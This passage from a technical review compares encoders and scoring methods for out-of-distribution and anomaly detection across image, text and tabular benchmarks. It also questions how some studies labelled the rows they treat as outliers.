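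A year later, Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2022) argued more generally, in the position paper *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations*, that better encoders explain most of the recent progress in anomaly detection. Their main evidence came from the most used image benchmark, built on CIFAR-10, a data set they called virtually solved. Each class serves in turn as the normal data and the other nine as anomalies. CSI had an average AUROC of 0.943. A nearest-neighbour score on DINO, a label-free encoder trained on ImageNet, reached 0.971, and 0.984 after some further label-free training on the normal images.

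These figures show that the encoder matters, but they don't show whether the score matters too, because the best results all use much the same simple score. Reiss and colleagues say that most density estimators perform very similarly on a given representation, though their tabular results are a partial exception. On embeddings from a method called GOAD, replacing the method's own anomaly score with plain nearest-neighbour distance raised the average AUROC from 0.782 to 0.876.

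Nearest neighbours on the raw table columns did better again, at 0.902, so learning a representation had not helped. They listed tabular data among several unsolved tasks. Another used photographs of vehicles as the normal data and bicycles as the anomalies. DINO reached 0.734 on photographs cropped to the object and 0.615 on whole scenes. On 3D scans, hand-designed descriptions of surface shape still beat learned features.

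Training without labels also gives even a perfect encoder no information about which anomalies its user wants to find. If one company wants to find new car models in traffic footage and another wants to find unusual driving, each company's anomalies are false alarms to the other.

An encoder that is better for one purpose isn't always better for another. Masked autoencoders learn by filling in hidden patches of an image, and had set records on several benchmarks after fine-tuning with labels. With a nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10, one of them reached 0.781, far below DINO's 0.971. The nearest neighbours it found for an image tended to share its colours rather than its subject. The claim that representation quality drives detection is therefore circular unless "representation quality" is defined independently of the detection results.

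### Two detectors on the same embeddings

To separate the encoder from the score, one has to vary both. Barkley and colleagues did this with two label-free detectors on frozen encoders, in 59 pairings of an encoder with a task (51 with images and 8 with text). One detector was the Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean. The other, ReSCOPED, is much more flexible. It trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the embeddings of normal inputs. This network estimates $s(z)$, the direction and steepness in which the density of embeddings rises around a point $z$. The detector then computes

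$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\nabla s(z)}$$

which compares the steepness of the density with its curvature. For a standard bell-shaped distribution in $d$ dimensions, $s(z)=-z$ and the formula reduces to $\lVert z\rVert^2/d$. In 100 dimensions nearly all samples have a length close to 10, so $T$ is close to 1. At the exact centre $T$ is 0, and although the density is highest there, samples almost never land nearby. ReSCOPED flags any value of $T$ that is rare among normal embeddings, whether it is high or low.

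The hardest image tests used 200 ImageNet classes as the normal data and two near-OOD collections, SSB-hard and NINCO, as the out-of-distribution data. The encoders were three sizes of DINOv3.

| DINOv3 size | Mahalanobis, SSB-hard | Mahalanobis, NINCO | ReSCOPED, SSB-hard | ReSCOPED, NINCO | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.714 | 0.700 | 0.617 | 0.612 | 0.093 |
| Base | 0.795 | 0.800 | 0.829 | 0.838 | 0.037 |
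| Large | 0.865 | 0.908 | 0.855 | 0.910 | 0.005 |

Moving from the small encoder to the large one raised the average AUROC by 0.18 for Mahalanobis and 0.27 for ReSCOPED, two to three times the widest gap between the detectors. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as encoders improve. However, as the gap shrinks, the better detector also changes, from Mahalanobis on the small encoder to ReSCOPED on the base one and back to Mahalanobis, by a slim margin, on the large one. The evidence for a trend is also thin because it comes from only three sizes of one encoder.

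The gap between the two detectors narrowed over successive generations of DINO, which gives this case some support. With base-size encoders on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis had a higher AUROC than ReSCOPED by 0.076 on the first generation, 0.058 on the second and 0.004 on the third. The gap was 0.110 on a supervised encoder of the same size. But a small gap in AUROC can be a large relative difference in errors. With the largest DINOv3 and house numbers as the out-of-distribution data, Mahalanobis reached 0.983 and ReSCOPED 0.969, so they put 1.7% and 3.1% of pairs in the wrong order, respectively. Both detectors did better on this test with the smallest encoder.

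The text experiments used the older encoder BERT and three sizes of Qwen3. On CLINC150, the set of user requests, the two detectors differed by at most 0.024 with any encoder. Mahalanobis rose from 0.791 with BERT to 0.903 with the largest Qwen3, and ReSCOPED rose from 0.815 to 0.900. The best BERT model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned for detection reached 0.821.

The pattern is different on the other text benchmark, which uses sentences from film reviews (SST) as the normal data and text from other sources as the foreign data. Mahalanobis did best with the old encoder, BERT, reaching 0.965, compared with 0.939, 0.934 and 0.951 with the three sizes of Qwen3. ReSCOPED reached 0.802, 0.764, 0.876 and 0.949 with the same four encoders, in the same order. For ReSCOPED on the smallest Qwen3, switching to Mahalanobis would have raised the AUROC by 0.175, almost as much as the 0.185 gained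 by moving to the largest Qwen3.

An analysis of variance makes this comparison more exact. It writes each AUROC as

$$\text{AUROC}_{e,s}=\mu+a_e+b_s+c_{e,s}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_e$ the effect of encoder $e$, $b_s$ the effect of score $s$, and $c_{e,s}$ whatever depends on the particular combination. Applied to the published AUROCs, it divides the variation as follows.

| Benchmark | Encoder | Score | Combination |
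|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 (average of both foreign sets) | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| CLINC150 | 97% | under 1% | 3% |
| SST | 25% | 49% | 26% |

The shares depend on the choice of encoders and scores, and including a wide range of encoders makes the encoder look more important. Even so, the encoder dominates on two of the benchmarks but not on the third.

Neither detector in these experiments learns a variance as the DUM does, so the results are only indirect evidence about learned uncertainty. But the DUM also uses only the embedding. If a diffusion model trained on the same embeddings rarely beats a plain distance, it would be surprising if a single learned variance did. This argument does not apply to TaU, which also takes the image as input.

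Barkley and colleagues also show how an operator could refuse an unfamiliar request, or send it elsewhere, before the model generates an answer. A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word, so its internal states for the prompt are available by then. They average those states in Qwen3-4B and score the average with ReSCOPED, which takes 5.4 milliseconds on one graphics card. In the demonstration, they rescored CLINC150 requests after every token (a word or piece of a word) and set the alarm at the 99th percentile of normal scores. Scores for the first few tokens were unstable, but a familiar request dropped below the threshold as its words accumulated, while an unfamiliar one stayed above it for most of its length. They don't report what share of unfamiliar requests this threshold catches. The Mahalanobis distance would probably work as well, since its AUROC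 was 0.903 against 0.900 for ReSCOPED, and it needs no second network.

Two other studies support this. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, audited a detector that runs a model 25 extra times with different parts switched off and measures how far the embedding moves. Across 19 test settings, the detector did not meaningfully improve on the Mahalanobis distance from a single run. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that frozen DINOv2 embeddings performed comparably to a more complex method that involved fine-tuning. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four out-of-distribution data sets.

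### Do the rankings really converge?

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detectors on image classifiers that were either convolutional networks trained from scratch or vision transformers that started from pretrained weights. The best detectors depended on both the network and the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. On the convolutional networks, scores based on the classifier's outputs did best on near-OOD inputs, and scores based on the geometry of the embeddings became stronger as the inputs grew less like the training data. On the transformers, the best detectors were mainly those that measure how much of an embedding lies outside the directions in which normal embeddings vary.

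The best detector also depended on the encoder in a test of 40 simple classifiers trained on frozen embeddings from two strong encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP. On near-OOD inputs, NeCo and ViM led with DINOv2, while with CLIP a score based on the distance to the classifier's decision boundary was among the best for all four normal data sets. Encoders with similar geometry tended to have similar detector rankings, with a correlation of 0.72. This suggests that the encoder matters partly because it determines which score works.

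Their largest test covered 47 ImageNet classifiers and eight foreign data sets, and measured regret, the extra ranking error from using a given detector instead of the best one for that classifier and data set. The best single detector, chosen with hindsight and used everywhere, had an average regret of 4.64. Drawing about eight detectors at random and using the best of them in each case reduced the average to 1.25. Several detectors are therefore usually close to the best, which partly supports convergence. But which detectors these are changes from case to case, and an operator with no foreign examples can't pick the best of eight.

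A small change to a score can also have a large effect when the encoder stays the same. In the same test, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an average regret of 16.0, and the version that first scales every embedding to length one had 7.2. *Mahalanobis++* (2025), which introduced the scaled version, explains that in some encoders, short embeddings get small Mahalanobis distances whether or not the input is normal, so the score misses foreign images with short embeddings. Scaling removes most of this dependence on length.

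Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, looked for the properties of an encoder that make Mahalanobis scores work well. Two properties, both measurable on normal data alone, tracked detection performance. The first is the number of directions in which embeddings vary within a small neighbourhood. The second is how steeply the spread within a class falls off from its widest direction to its narrowest, which matters because the Mahalanobis distance gives the narrowest directions the most weight. Detection worked better on encoders for which the product of these two numbers was lower. Classification accuracy did not predict detection well, and encoders more than 10 points apart in accuracy often detected out-of-distribution images about equally well.

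They then divided each embedding by a power of its length, $z/\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}$, which changes nothing at $\beta=0$ and gives every embedding length one at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.5$, lengths of 4 and 16 become 2 and 4. They chose $\beta$ for each encoder from the normal data and compared detectors on 12 ImageNet encoders, with cut-offs that accept 95% of normal images. On average over five foreign data sets, the adjusted Mahalanobis distance accepted 35.3% of foreign images, the plain one 37.2%, nearest neighbours 40.1%, and the classifier's highest class probability 52.7%. Across the 12 encoders, the plain Mahalanobis distance ranged from 25.3% to 45.7%. The choice of encoder therefore changed the result by about 20 points, and the choice among the three distance scores changed it by about 5. The classifier's highest class probability accepted at least 12 points more foreign images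 than any of the distance scores.

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, found an even larger gap of this kind. They trained a simple classifier to recognise dishes, using a frozen encoder trained without labels (MoCo-v2), and took ImageNet photographs as the foreign data. The classifier's highest class probability gave an AUROC of 0.687, while nearest neighbours on the same embeddings gave 0.998. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the figures were 0.492 and 1.000, but the perfect score may partly reflect blur, because CIFAR images are enlarged from 32 pixels and ImageNet photographs are sharp. The food photographs don't have this problem, and Barkley and colleagues prevented it in their CIFAR tests by first shrinking the images to a common size.

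Even on one strong encoder, the best detector depends on the test set. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares 21 detectors on EVA02, a large encoder, and different detectors come first on a set of plants, a cleaned collection of standard test images, and a third set drawn from ImageNet's larger catalogue. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) also found no overall winner among some 40 methods. The convergence that Barkley and colleagues describe therefore holds for some pairs of embedding-based scores on strong encoders, but not for detectors in general.

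Two detectors that tie may also both miss differences that the representation captures. Balachandran gave a simple linear classifier labelled examples of the foreign class, and it separated them from normal inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00 over the 19 settings. No label-free detector matched it. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the linear classifier reached 0.882, while every label-free detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60. Some of that gap may be impossible to close without labels, since a label-free detector has no information about which differences matter. But the gap still leaves room for better uncertainty scores on existing encoders.

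### Has the encoder already seen the "unseen" classes?

Modern encoders learn from so many images that few everyday objects are new to them. Rafiee, Gholamipoorfard and colleagues (2022) raised this problem in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling* for encoders trained with labels on ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share many classes with ImageNet but none with each other, so an encoder that has learned to separate these classes has effectively already learned to tell the two datasets apart. They add that pretraining helps less when the out-of-distribution data shares no classes with ImageNet, as with images of house numbers.

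Results vary widely when CIFAR-100 is the normal data and CIFAR-10 is the foreign data. Rafiee and colleagues reached 0.70 with an encoder trained on CIFAR-100 and rotated ImageNet photographs. ReSCOPED reached 0.943 with the largest frozen DINOv3 encoder, close to the results of encoders fine-tuned with labels. DINOv3 was trained without labels, so it never learned the class boundaries directly, but its training photographs almost certainly included cats, trucks and ships, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. Either better general features or this prior exposure would produce the gain. *In or Out?* (2023), which introduced NINCO, found that pretraining on larger data sets generally helps detection, especially for scores based on embeddings, but this finding has the same ambiguity.

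Some results suggest that an encoder's exposure to foreign data during training is not decisive. Xiao and colleagues' encoder had trained on ImageNet, but when ImageNet photographs were the foreign data, it scored 0.918, slightly below the 0.933 of CSI, whose encoder had trained only on CIFAR-10.

Including a class in the encoder's training data also has a different effect from including it in the detector's. Balachandran describes a document benchmark in which memos were meant to be the foreign class, but the normal data used to fit the detector included them. The Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.555 because it was fitted with memos as normal. After he removed the memos and retrained the model, its score rose to 0.937. An encoder trained on a class can give that class a separate region, which makes it easier to detect as long as the detector's normal data doesn't include it.

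Whether exposure is a flaw depends on the use. A photo service will receive images of objects that are common on the web, so an encoder trained on such objects is an advantage. That training doesn't help a hospital find a tumour type that nobody has described, so a benchmark of familiar animals will overstate how well the same detector works there.

### An experiment that would separate the two

A decisive test would try every combination of several encoders and several scores, as Barkley and colleagues did, but would also control what the encoders have seen. Researchers would train the same architecture at several sizes on a photo collection without the test classes and their close relatives. They would then train matching encoders on the original collection with an equal number of random photographs removed. Any difference between the two sets of encoders would come from exposure to the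 removed classes, not from the amount of data.

*OpenPatch* (2023) reports half of this experiment for 3D shapes. Its researchers retrained an encoder without any class that matched or was related to a test class. Performance fell slightly, but their method still outperformed its competitors. They attribute most of the drop to the smaller training set. Comparing the matched encoders would test that explanation.

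The scores should include the Mahalanobis distance with and without length scaling, nearest neighbours, ReSCOPED, the DUM and TaU. Each would have to run on the same frozen encoders, so TaU would have to be the version that Zhang and colleagues added to already trained encoders. The experimenters would also rank the encoders beforehand by something other than detection performance, such as Janiak and colleagues' two geometric measures, to avoid circularity.

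If the representation matters more than the uncertainty score, the encoder effect $a_e$ should account for most of the variation on every benchmark, including those like SST, and should still do so after the test classes are removed. If learned uncertainty adds something beyond the representation, the DUM and TaU should have a positive score effect $b_s$ across encoders. A large combination term $c_{e,s}$ would mean that how good an encoder is depends on the score it is paired with, and vice versa.

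## The case that detectors answer the wrong question

Testing every encoder with every score would show which combination ranks unusual inputs best, but Li and colleagues doubt that any of these scores measures the right thing. A dog isn't inherently hard to tell from a car or a truck, but training a network only to separate cars from trucks doesn't require it to represent what makes a dog different. The dog may also share the features that the network uses to recognise trucks.

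The criticism applies mainly to detectors built on supervised classifiers, which come in two families. Feature-based scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an input's embedding lies from the training embeddings. Confidence-based scores, such as the highest class probability, measure how clearly the classifier's output favors one known class. An operator wants to know whether the input came from a different source than the training data, and neither kind of score is enough to determine this.

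### Missing features and irrelevant ones

In the simplest demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The classifier was about 95% accurate on the three classes, but the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from those classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The embeddings of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats, because nothing in the training task required a feature that distinguishes the two.

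To see how far this problem extends, Li and colleagues took four classifiers trained on ImageNet and trained an "oracle" for each, a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both normal and foreign embeddings. Real detectors don't have this advantage, yet even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes outside ImageNet's standard thousand. They call the remaining error irreducible for any score computed from the embedding. That is slightly too strong, because the oracle can only draw flat boundaries, and a curved one, like those the Mahalanobis distance draws, might do better. The oracle's error is a reasonable estimate of how much information the embedding lacks, but it does not prove that the information is missing.

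Detection can also fail when the embedding contains the necessary information. An embedding has hundreds of directions, and only a few distinguish a given kind of foreign input. The Mahalanobis distance sums over all of them, so the rest add noise. Li and colleagues computed principal components (the directions in which the data vary most) from normal and foreign images together, reduced the embeddings to between 32 and 256 components, and kept the number that gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the two vision transformers among the four classifiers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

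However, this selection used the foreign images and did not transfer to other datasets. On one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. Two published scores designed to discount irrelevant directions using only normal data gave the transformers little or no improvement.

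### Unclear classes and confident mistakes

A classifier computes its class probabilities from the embedding, so confidence-based scores also suffer from missing features. They can also fail because many ImageNet photographs show several objects that each have a class, and a good classifier should be unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the normal data, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Classifiers were also often confident about pictures of striped textures, which confidence-based scores flagged no better than chance. When the threshold on the highest class probability was set to accept 95% of normal images, it also accepted 66.5% of foreign images on average, over 14 networks and three foreign collections.

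The same pattern appeared in text. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on familiar pairs. Four confidence scores accepted at least 95% of the pairs from a collection based on image captions, and 83% to 88% of the pairs from another based on Wikipedia questions. The caption pairs are weak evidence of failure, though, because they pose the same task with the same three possible answers. The model may well get them right, and then accepting them does no harm.

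Several common remedies did not solve the problem. One is to measure uncertainty about the model's weights, but that uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, even though foreign inputs do not become rarer. In a small test, detection got worse as the training set grew. Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network detected bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A third remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to have low confidence on a sample of foreign images. It improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes that looked different. A hospital usually wants its model to read scans from a new machine correctly, so a method that only lowers the model's confidence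 on those scans can be counterproductive.

### Why a density model does not settle the matter

A density model seems to escape these objections. It needs no class labels, and it estimates how probable each input is under the training source. But the odds that an input is foreign depend on more than that:

$$\frac{P(\text{foreign}\mid x)}{P(\text{normal}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{foreign})}{p(x\mid\text{normal})}\times\frac{P(\text{foreign})}{P(\text{normal})}$$

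A density model supplies only $p(x\mid\text{normal})$. Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal data from a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model centred very far to the left fits the normal data poorly but flags large values first and reaches 0.921, the best possible result. If the foreign data were centred on −2 instead, the perfect model would still get 0.855 and the inaccurate one 0.079. The inaccurate model does better only when its centre happens to be shifted away from the foreign data, so the example is no reason to prefer inaccurate densities when the foreign source is unknown.

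*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that density is the optimal score if foreign data are spread uniformly, since $p(x\mid\text{foreign})$ is then constant. But whether data are uniform depends on the coordinates. Images spread uniformly over pixel values look like random noise, and their embeddings need not be uniform. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) cites a related result by Le Lan and Dinh, that even a perfect density model is unreliable because density changes with the representation of the data. In the earlier example, the encoder stretches a line so that densities of 5 and 0.56 both become 1. The ratio in the formula above would not change, because stretching multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

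In practice, a density model can give unfamiliar images a higher density than images like those it was trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a network that computes an exact density for each image, on CIFAR-10. They reported densities in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. The training images averaged 3.386, new CIFAR-10 images 3.464, and photos of house numbers 2.389. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so the gap between new CIFAR-10 images and house numbers is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of about $2^{3300}$ in density. Two other kinds of density model also gave house numbers the higher density. A model trained on house numbers, however, correctly gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density.

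This is partly because pixel values vary less in the house-number images. A bell curve fitted to widely spread data is highest in the middle, so it gives new data bunched near the middle a higher density than it gives the training data.

### The typical-set explanation

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed a more general explanation. The probability that a sample falls in a region is the region's density multiplied by its volume, and in many dimensions vastly more of the volume is far from the centre. Samples from a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions have lengths close to $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$, even though the density is about $e^{1536}$ times higher at the centre than at that distance. The thin shell where samples fall is called the typical set. A model may therefore assign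 a high density to images of house numbers but almost never generate one, and samples from the CIFAR-10 model indeed never looked like house numbers.

This suggests flagging inputs that are too likely as well as ones that are too unlikely. For a batch of $M$ images, the test compares the average of $-\log p(x)$ with its expected value $H$, the entropy, and flags the batch if

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-H\right|>\epsilon$$

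Nalisnick and colleagues estimated $H$ from the training images and set $\epsilon$ using held-out normal images, which kept false alarms on CIFAR-10 near 1%. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten.

A monitor usually has to classify inputs one at a time, and even large batches do not always help. The same model flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100. Glow trained on celebrity faces assigned CIFAR images almost exactly the same densities as new faces, so no density cut-off could have separated them.

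The typical set may also be the wrong explanation. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) argues that the models fit the data poorly. If the data form two narrow clumps, at −1 and 1, and the model is a single bell curve, the best fit is centred on 0, where the model's density is highest but there are no data. This failure occurs in one dimension, so it does not depend on the geometry of high-dimensional shells. Song and colleagues also found that a test for both unusually high and unusually low densities was unreliable.

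Their remedy rescales a network's internal values using the mean and variance of the current batch instead of the training set. In a density model trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the score for images of house numbers from 2.44 to 11.10 bits per dimension, while the score for CIFAR-10 images rose only from 3.48 to 3.51. The remedy works well when the whole batch is out-of-distribution, which again makes it less useful for detecting a single odd input. Poor model fit and the typical set could both contribute to the failure, and *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that even a simple Gaussian model can reproduce it.

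Li and colleagues object that "typical" depends on what is measured. In 100 dimensions, the centre of a standard bell-shaped distribution has a highly unusual length, but the average of its coordinates is 0, exactly as expected. A point whose coordinates all equal 1 has a typical length of 10, but its average is ten standard deviations from the expected value. The formal definition settles the choice by using density, which makes typicality depend on the coordinates again.

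### What carries over to label-free embeddings

Density models fitted to CIFAR-10 pixels can give house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. Fitting the model to embeddings instead removes this failure. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) fitted a diffusion model to the embeddings of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and it gave house numbers the lower density. They also tested label-free encoders with ImageNet as the normal data. With DINOv2, density had an average AUROC of 0.932 over four out-of-distribution datasets, against 0.931 for nearest neighbours. With a masked autoencoder, density had 0.638 and nearest neighbours 0.666.

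They also found that density models that fitted normal DINOv2 embeddings better were better detectors. Li and colleagues found the opposite on embeddings from a supervised classifier. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance in the Mahalanobis distance with one that treats all directions alike, the fit to normal data steadily worsened while detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Balachandran saw a similar effect in most of his tests. His explanation is that normal and foreign inputs differed mainly in directions where normal data vary widely, which the Mahalanobis distance weights least. The opposing findings come from different encoders and density models, so neither supports a general rule about fit and detection.

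The argument about missing features applies only partly to unsupervised encoders. A contrastive encoder is trained to tell each photograph from many others, and this training favours keeping details that a classifier can discard. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves, under idealised assumptions, that a classifier trained on a single kind of image loses the features that identify that kind. For example, a classifier that names diseases from X-rays does not need to recognise that an image is an X-ray, although doing so would help it reject a holiday photograph.

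Training without labels can also miss the information that distinguishes classes. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that if the training task and the classes depend on independent parts of the input, the most compressed representation that solves the task contains nothing about the classes. They tested this by holding out a quarter of the classes in each of three collections as the foreign data. The AUROCs were as follows.

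| Detector | Facial expressions | Car models | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier, highest class probability | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |

A new expression leaves most of a familiar face unchanged, and SimCLR can tell photographs of people apart without using their expressions. The theorem assumes perfect compression and exact independence, which real encoders only approximate. The SimCLR encoders were probably also weak, since they were trained from scratch on small collections of 64-pixel images. The best scores for a detector built on the pretrained encoder CLIP were much higher on cars (0.811) and dishes (0.849), but only 0.587 on expressions. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to CLIP's pretraining captions, which often name cars and dishes but use words such as "angry"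 for things other than faces.

The argument about irrelevant directions applies in full. Balachandran proves that the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector depends on how far the foreign inputs have shifted, in units of the normal spread, and not on the direction of the shift. A detector fitted only to normal data, such as the DUM, cannot learn which direction matters, whether or not the encoder used labels. Without classes there is no confusion between known classes, but a blurred photograph from the familiar source can still get a high variance, which is a similar mistake.

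### Replies, and what would decide the question

One reply is that stronger encoders will learn the missing features. Barkley and colleagues' results with larger encoders support this, and Li and colleagues' results partly support it. When Li and colleagues used the highest class probability as a detector, it accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images with a standard ImageNet classifier, but 56% with their largest DINOv2 encoder. Even with that encoder, the oracle's error stayed above 5%, and the best of six real detectors did worse than the oracle on all 12 encoders they compared.

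Earlier layers of a network also hold some information that the final embedding lacks. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, use only normal data to score how surprisingly an image's representation changes from one layer to the next. Adding this score to existing detectors reduced the share of foreign images they accepted in 131 of 152 comparisons.

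Another reply is that a detector can be useful even if it measures something slightly different from what we want to know. People install smoke alarms to warn of fire, although the alarms detect airborne particles, because the two usually occur together. Balachandran responds directly to Li and colleagues with tests in which label-free detectors usually came much closer to the performance of a classifier given labelled foreign examples than they did on the newsgroup posts. The gap in AUROC was 0.001 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and 0.02 to 0.10 in most near-OOD tests. He had earlier reported that the gap grows as foreign data become more similar to normal data, but retracted this because his measure of similarity was itself a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation changed from −0.79 to −0.035. An operator therefore can't assume that the gap will be small just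 because the expected foreign inputs look quite different from normal data.

How much a missed detection matters also varies. According to Yang and colleagues, mistaking a new disease for a known one is acceptable in a system meant only to detect whether any disease is present. They add that a collection of Second World War aircraft can be complete because nobody will build a new type, but a collection of diseases can't include future ones.

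A fair test would fix one encoder and one label-free score in advance. Other researchers would then choose many foreign collections, near and far, with classes the encoder had never seen, and train a flexible, non-linear oracle on each. If the score's AUROC was within about 0.02 of the oracle's on nearly all of them, and the oracle's was close to 1, the objection would matter little in practice. If the gap stayed near 0.10 as encoders grew, and the most useful directions kept changing between collections, that would be strong evidence for Li and colleagues' objection. An oracle AUROC well below 1 would also support them, but the fault would then be in the encoder, and a new score could not fix it.

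## Were the tabular tasks about anomalies?

Li and colleagues' objection mostly concerns images and text, where an encoder may have dropped the features that set an unusual input apart. A detector can read the columns of a table of measurements directly. Wu and Goodman report their largest gains over older methods on 14 such tables, so much of the case for the DUM depends on whether the rows labelled as outliers in those tables are actually unusual.

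### From classes to outliers

The tables come from the UCI repository, a public archive of machine-learning data. *Rapid Distance-Based Outlier Detection via Sampling* (Sugiyama and Borgwardt, 2013) had already used the same 14 tables to compare seven label-free detectors, and Wu and Goodman largely followed its data preparation. Most were classification datasets, so their rows had class labels but no anomaly labels. Sugiyama and Borgwardt therefore treated the smallest class in each table as the outliers, except in KDD1999, a log of network connections.

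For three of the tables, Wu and Goodman also dropped most of the classes and kept only a few similar ones as normal. In their version of OptDigits, a set of handwritten digits, the outliers are 554 zeros and the normal rows are 1,134 threes and nines. MFeat, another set of digits, has 200 zeros as outliers and 400 sixes and nines as normal rows. In both sets, the outlier class is about as large as each of the normal ones.

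Sugiyama and Borgwardt quote a standard definition by Hawkins, that an outlier deviates so much from the other observations that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. A handwritten zero does come from a different process than a nine, but one of 554 zeros doesn't deviate much from the other observations, because a third of them are also zeros.

Wu and Goodman's written rules also don't match their own counts in two places. Their appendix lists the letters C, D and E as the outliers in Isolet, a set of spoken letters, and all other letters as normal. Three letters out of 26 would be about 12% of the recordings, but the results table has 240 outliers among 960 rows, or 25%. Three normal letters and one outlier letter would fit those counts. The appendix also names benign tumours as the outliers in Wdbc, a set of breast tumours, but the outlier count of 212 is the number of malignant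 ones. If the code followed the appendix, it scored the detectors on the reverse of the intended task.

### The ten baselines

Four of the ten baselines rely on distances between rows. The nearest-neighbour score works as it does on embeddings, but uses the table's columns. Rapid sampling, which Sugiyama and Borgwardt introduced, draws one random sample of 20 rows and scores every row by its distance to the closest row in the sample. It took 3.5 seconds on the 4.9 million rows of KDD1999, where the nearest-neighbour score took 31 days. LeSiNN draws many small samples and averages the distances. REPEN uses LeSiNN's ranking as a first guess at which rows are outliers, then trains a network to embed the rows so that two presumed normal rows are more alike than a presumed normal row and a presumed outlier.

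The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of rows around a given row with the density around its neighbours. A row just outside a tight cluster can therefore stand out, even if the same gap would be unremarkable in a sparse region. Angle-based detection measures the angles between the directions from one row to pairs of others. These angles vary widely for a row in the middle of the data, which has other rows all around it, but vary little for a row far outside, because the others all lie in roughly the same direction.

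Three more baselines build a model of the normal rows. The elliptic envelope fits a bell-shaped distribution to the most tightly packed part of the data and scores each row by its Mahalanobis distance from the centre. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the rows and scores each row by how far outside the boundary it lies. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, compresses each row through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Rows that it reconstructs badly get high scores.

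The last baseline, isolation forest, repeatedly splits a sample of rows at random values of random columns until each row is alone. Unusual rows need fewer splits. If $h$ is the average number of splits for a row over many such trees, the score is

$$2^{-h/c}$$

where $c$ is the number of splits expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for the usual 256 rows. A row that is alone after 4 splits scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 splits scores 0.44.

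### Ten wins, a tie and three losses

The following table gives Wu and Goodman's AUROCs, multiplied by 100, with the datasets ordered by their share of outliers. The shares come from the row counts.

| Data set | Rows | Outliers | Share | Best baseline | DUM | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | pairs of patient records | pairs from one person | 0.4% | 99.9 (two methods) | 99.9 | 0.0 |
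| CoverType | plots of forest | cottonwood and willow | 1.0% | 95.1 (REPEN) | 91.4 | −3.7 |
| Statlog | patches of satellite images | damp grey soil | 9.7% | 84.5 (autoencoder) | 89.2 | 4.7 |
| KDD1999 | network connections | logged-in connections | 14.4% | 85.5 (REPEN) | 98.0 | 12.5 |
| Skin | colours of pixels | skin | 20.8% | 89.2 (elliptic envelope) | 96.2 | 7.0 |
| Isolet | spoken letters | probably one letter | 25.0% | 93.3 (nearest neighbours) | 100.0 | 6.7 |
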